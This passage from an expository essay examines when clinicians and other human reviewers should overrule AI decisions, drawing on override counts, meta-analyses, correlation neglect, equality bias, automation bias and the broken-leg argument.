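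In the knee MRI study, the clinicians made 1,548 decisions. The AI was right in 1,242 of them, and the final decisions were right in 1,196, a loss of 46. Overrides account for 36 of these, because 202 were correct and 238 were wrong. The other 10 come from 12 cases in which a clinician abandoned an answer that the AI had supported, which was a mistake in 11 cases and correct in one. Campagner and colleagues extend their theorem to cover such reversals by adding the correct ones to the gains and the wrong ones to the losses.

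The clinician's first answer differed from the AI's in 507 of the 1,548 decisions. The AI was right in 284 of these and the clinician in 223, so to match the AI's accuracy, clinicians needed to be at least 1.27 times as likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong as when it was right. They overruled it in 91% of the cases where it was wrong and 84% of those where it was right, which is only 1.08 times as often.

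The failures seem to come from clinicians keeping their own wrong answers, rather than from the "dominance trap" Campagner and colleagues describe, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. In the four unsuccessful studies, clinicians who were right at first kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time when the AI was wrong, so they rarely failed to correct it. But they also kept 59% to 84% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. In three of the four studies, wrong overrides would have outnumbered correct ones even if no clinician had ever given up a right answer.

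### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger collection of experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Across 370 comparisons, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both partners when the human was the stronger one (g = 0.46) but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

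Two tasks from one of their experiments show the contrast. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. People would also score 69% if they overruled the AI at random in two out of every nine disagreements. In classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its advice. Choosing at random between their own answers and the AI's would give them at most 81%, so they must have had some sense of when to follow the AI.

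Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. Part of the pattern may also arise because a stronger human is right in more of the disagreements, so the same habits of overruling produce more correct overrides. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because nobody assigned people to be the stronger or the weaker partner. The results also varied greatly between experiments, and people may use AI differently outside the laboratory.

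In the meta-analysis, showing people the AI's confidence, or an explanation of its answer, made no significant difference on average. This doesn't contradict Li and Steyvers's finding that informative confidence helps, because the meta-analysis recorded whether a system displayed confidence, not how well that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a successor that covers generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. AI agents searched the literature, selected studies and extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. The human checks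 on the agents' work were small, but the result agrees with the one obtained by hand.

In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it.

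People might improve if they could learn when the AI fails. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the first meta-analysis and found that only 10 had told participants the right answer after each case. The typical participant judged 30 cases in one session without feedback. When people received both feedback and AI explanations, the human–AI combination tended to beat the better partner alone (g = 0.30, though the range of plausible values includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, it did worse than the better partner (g = −0.31). This analysis compares different studies, and only 24 of the 370 results come from studies with both feedback and explanations, so it is a reason to run experiments on feedback but not yet evidence that feedback works.

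### Counting the same evidence twice

A person can reason carefully and still overrule a better AI too often. Suppose a symptom is four times as likely in sick patients as in healthy ones. The AI has already taken the symptom into account and puts the chance of illness at 30%. A doctor who notices the symptom and treats it as new evidence multiplies the AI's odds of 3:7 by 4, gets 63% instead of the correct 30%, and overrules the AI.

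This mistake is called correlation neglect, and Amin and colleagues work out when it makes advice harmful. In their model, the human and the AI each estimate an unknown number from a pool of noisy clues, and the loss is the squared error. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. Let τ₀, τ_H and τ_A be the precision (one divided by the variance) of the prior knowledge, the human's evidence and the AI's evidence, and let T be their sum. A person who wrongly treats the two bodies of evidence as independent has an average loss of

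1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The first term is the loss if the evidence really were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. The human alone has a loss of 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) and the AI alone 1/(τ₀ + τ_A). Which of the three is lowest depends on the overlap and on how good the AI is. When the prior and the human's evidence are equally precise, the formulas give:

| Overlap | Human alone is best when the AI's precision, relative to the human's, is | Human with AI is best | AI alone is best |
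|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | never | below 1.71 | above 1.71 |
| 60% | below 0.40 | 0.40 to 1.21 | above 1.21 |
| 80% | below 1 | never | above 1 |

Advice always helps a human who already has less than half of the AI's clues, though a sufficiently good AI is still better alone. With more overlap, advice from a weak AI makes the human's judgments worse. Above an overlap of 75% in this case, the assisted human is never the best choice. A human who allowed correctly for the overlap would do at least as well as the AI at every level, so the AI's advantage over the assisted human comes entirely from the human's failure to do this.

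Double counting gives the human's own evidence too much influence. With a 60% overlap and an AI 1.2 times as precise as the human, that evidence gets 54% of the total weight when it should get 43%. The model is about estimates of a quantity, not yes-or-no verdicts, so its thresholds don't transfer directly to the running example.

There is some evidence that professionals make this mistake. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its signal as independent of their own.

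### Treating unequal partners as equals

People can also give themselves too much weight by assuming that their partner is about as good as they are. In *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (2015), Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues had pairs of people in Denmark, Iran and China make joint decisions about what they saw, and estimated how much weight each person gave to the other's opinion. The weights were nearly equal whatever the difference in ability, even when people received explicit feedback about the difference or earned money for the pair's accuracy.

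According to *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making*, a later experiment with the same kind of task, the better member of a pair gives too much weight to the worse one's opinion, and the worse member gives too little to the better one's. When a human has the final say over an AI, only the human's bias affects the decision, so a weaker human who makes the same mistake overrules the AI too often.

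When the human treats the AI as an equal, how much accuracy the pair loses depends on what the judges share. If they share only verdicts, the human overrules the AI in half of their disagreements, and the pair is right 87.5% of the time in the running example. If they share numerical readings, averaging them equally raises this to 93.3%, and weighting them by precision raises it to 96.8%.

It is less clear that people treat a machine this way. *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that the bias may help people avoid conflict or spread responsibility for difficult decisions. People have little reason to avoid conflict with software, and a wish to share the blame could even push a reviewer towards accepting the AI's answer.

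### Adopting the AI's mistakes

A reviewer who trusts the AI too much fails in the opposite way. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2023 mammography study in which radiologists received suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. They also describe an experiment in which recruiters given a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict also often accepted the verdict when it was wrong.

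In the colorectal study, endoscopists were right and the AI was wrong in 1,494 cases, and the endoscopists switched to the wrong answer in 540 (36%) of them. The pair still did better than either alone because accepting the AI's answer also corrected 827 of the endoscopists' mistakes. In the knee study, clinicians switched to a wrong answer only 21 times but wrongly overrode the AI 238 times. Giving clinicians the final say can therefore lead mostly to wrong switches or mostly to wrong overrides.

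A reviewer who trusts the AI too much and never objects is as accurate as the AI alone, and so will have a higher average accuracy than one who often objects wrongly. But the reviewer who never objects also approves all of the AI's mistakes, 5 in every 100 cases in the running example, so the approval gives no extra protection to anyone who relies on it as a second check.

Compliance is most dangerous when the AI gets worse. If the AI's accuracy drops to 45%, as in the bad situations of the previous section, so does the compliant reviewer's, while a reviewer judging independently would still be right 80% of the time. Compliance also makes a drop harder to detect. An organisation can detect that an AI has slipped from 95% to 80% by counting how often the judges agree, which takes about 145 cases if the human records an independent verdict. If the human reads the AI's answer first and adopts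 it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed, agreement falls only from 88.5% to 84%, and detection takes about 340 cases. If the human always adopts the AI's answer, agreement stays at 100% and this method can't detect the drop.

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's keeps their verdict independent, but it may not improve the final decision. In a trial with 70 clinicians, *From Tool to Teammate* compared an AI that gave its opinion before the clinician did with one that gave it after. In both versions, the AI then summarized where the two agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, which was not a significant difference. Those using conventional resources scored 75%. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the clinicians' score in either version.

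Margondai and colleagues recommend planting known errors among the AI's answers and counting how many the reviewers catch. This measures excessive trust directly, but the test should also count how often reviewers override correct answers, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

### Facts the AI cannot see

A defender of the human's final say can reply that a reviewer may override the AI because they know something it doesn't, rather than at random or only because they feel sure. This is usually called the broken-leg case, after an example the psychologist Paul Meehl gave in 1954. A formula may predict well whether someone will go to the cinema, but anyone who learns that the person has just broken a leg should set the prediction aside. Amin and colleagues distinguish clues an AI can access, such as test results and records, from those it cannot, such as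 some of what a doctor observes in the room.

The reply is right in principle, but the studies above hardly test it. The seven clinical studies used stored scans, heart traces and video clips, so clinicians had little chance to notice anything about a patient that was not in the recording. People who meet the patient or customer could do better.

But the fact must be both new and strong enough to outweigh the AI's odds of 19:1. A broken leg would easily be enough, but the patient merely seeming unwell may not be.

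Suppose in the running example the human learns such a fact in 2 of the 4 disagreements where the human is right, and is misled by an apparent one in 0.5 of the 19 where the AI is right. Overruling only in these cases raises accuracy to 96.5%. In the remaining 20.5 disagreements, the AI is right 18.5 times. If the human also overrules on ordinary hunches, which are no better than chance at finding the AI's errors, the gain disappears once they do so in about one in eleven of these remaining cases. So the right to overrule on special knowledge helps only if people rarely overrule without such knowledge.

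An organisation can check whether overruling the AI helps by asking reviewers to record their reason for each override and then finding the correct answers for a sample. If only half of all overrides were right, a sample of 50 would contain 32 or more right ones only about 3% of the time, so a result that high would be good evidence that overruling helps. To see whether special knowledge is responsible, the organisation can score overrides that cite a fact outside the AI's data separately from those that only interpret the same data differently. The answer can change when the AI gets access to new records or sensors, because its verdict may then already reflect facts that only the reviewer knew before.
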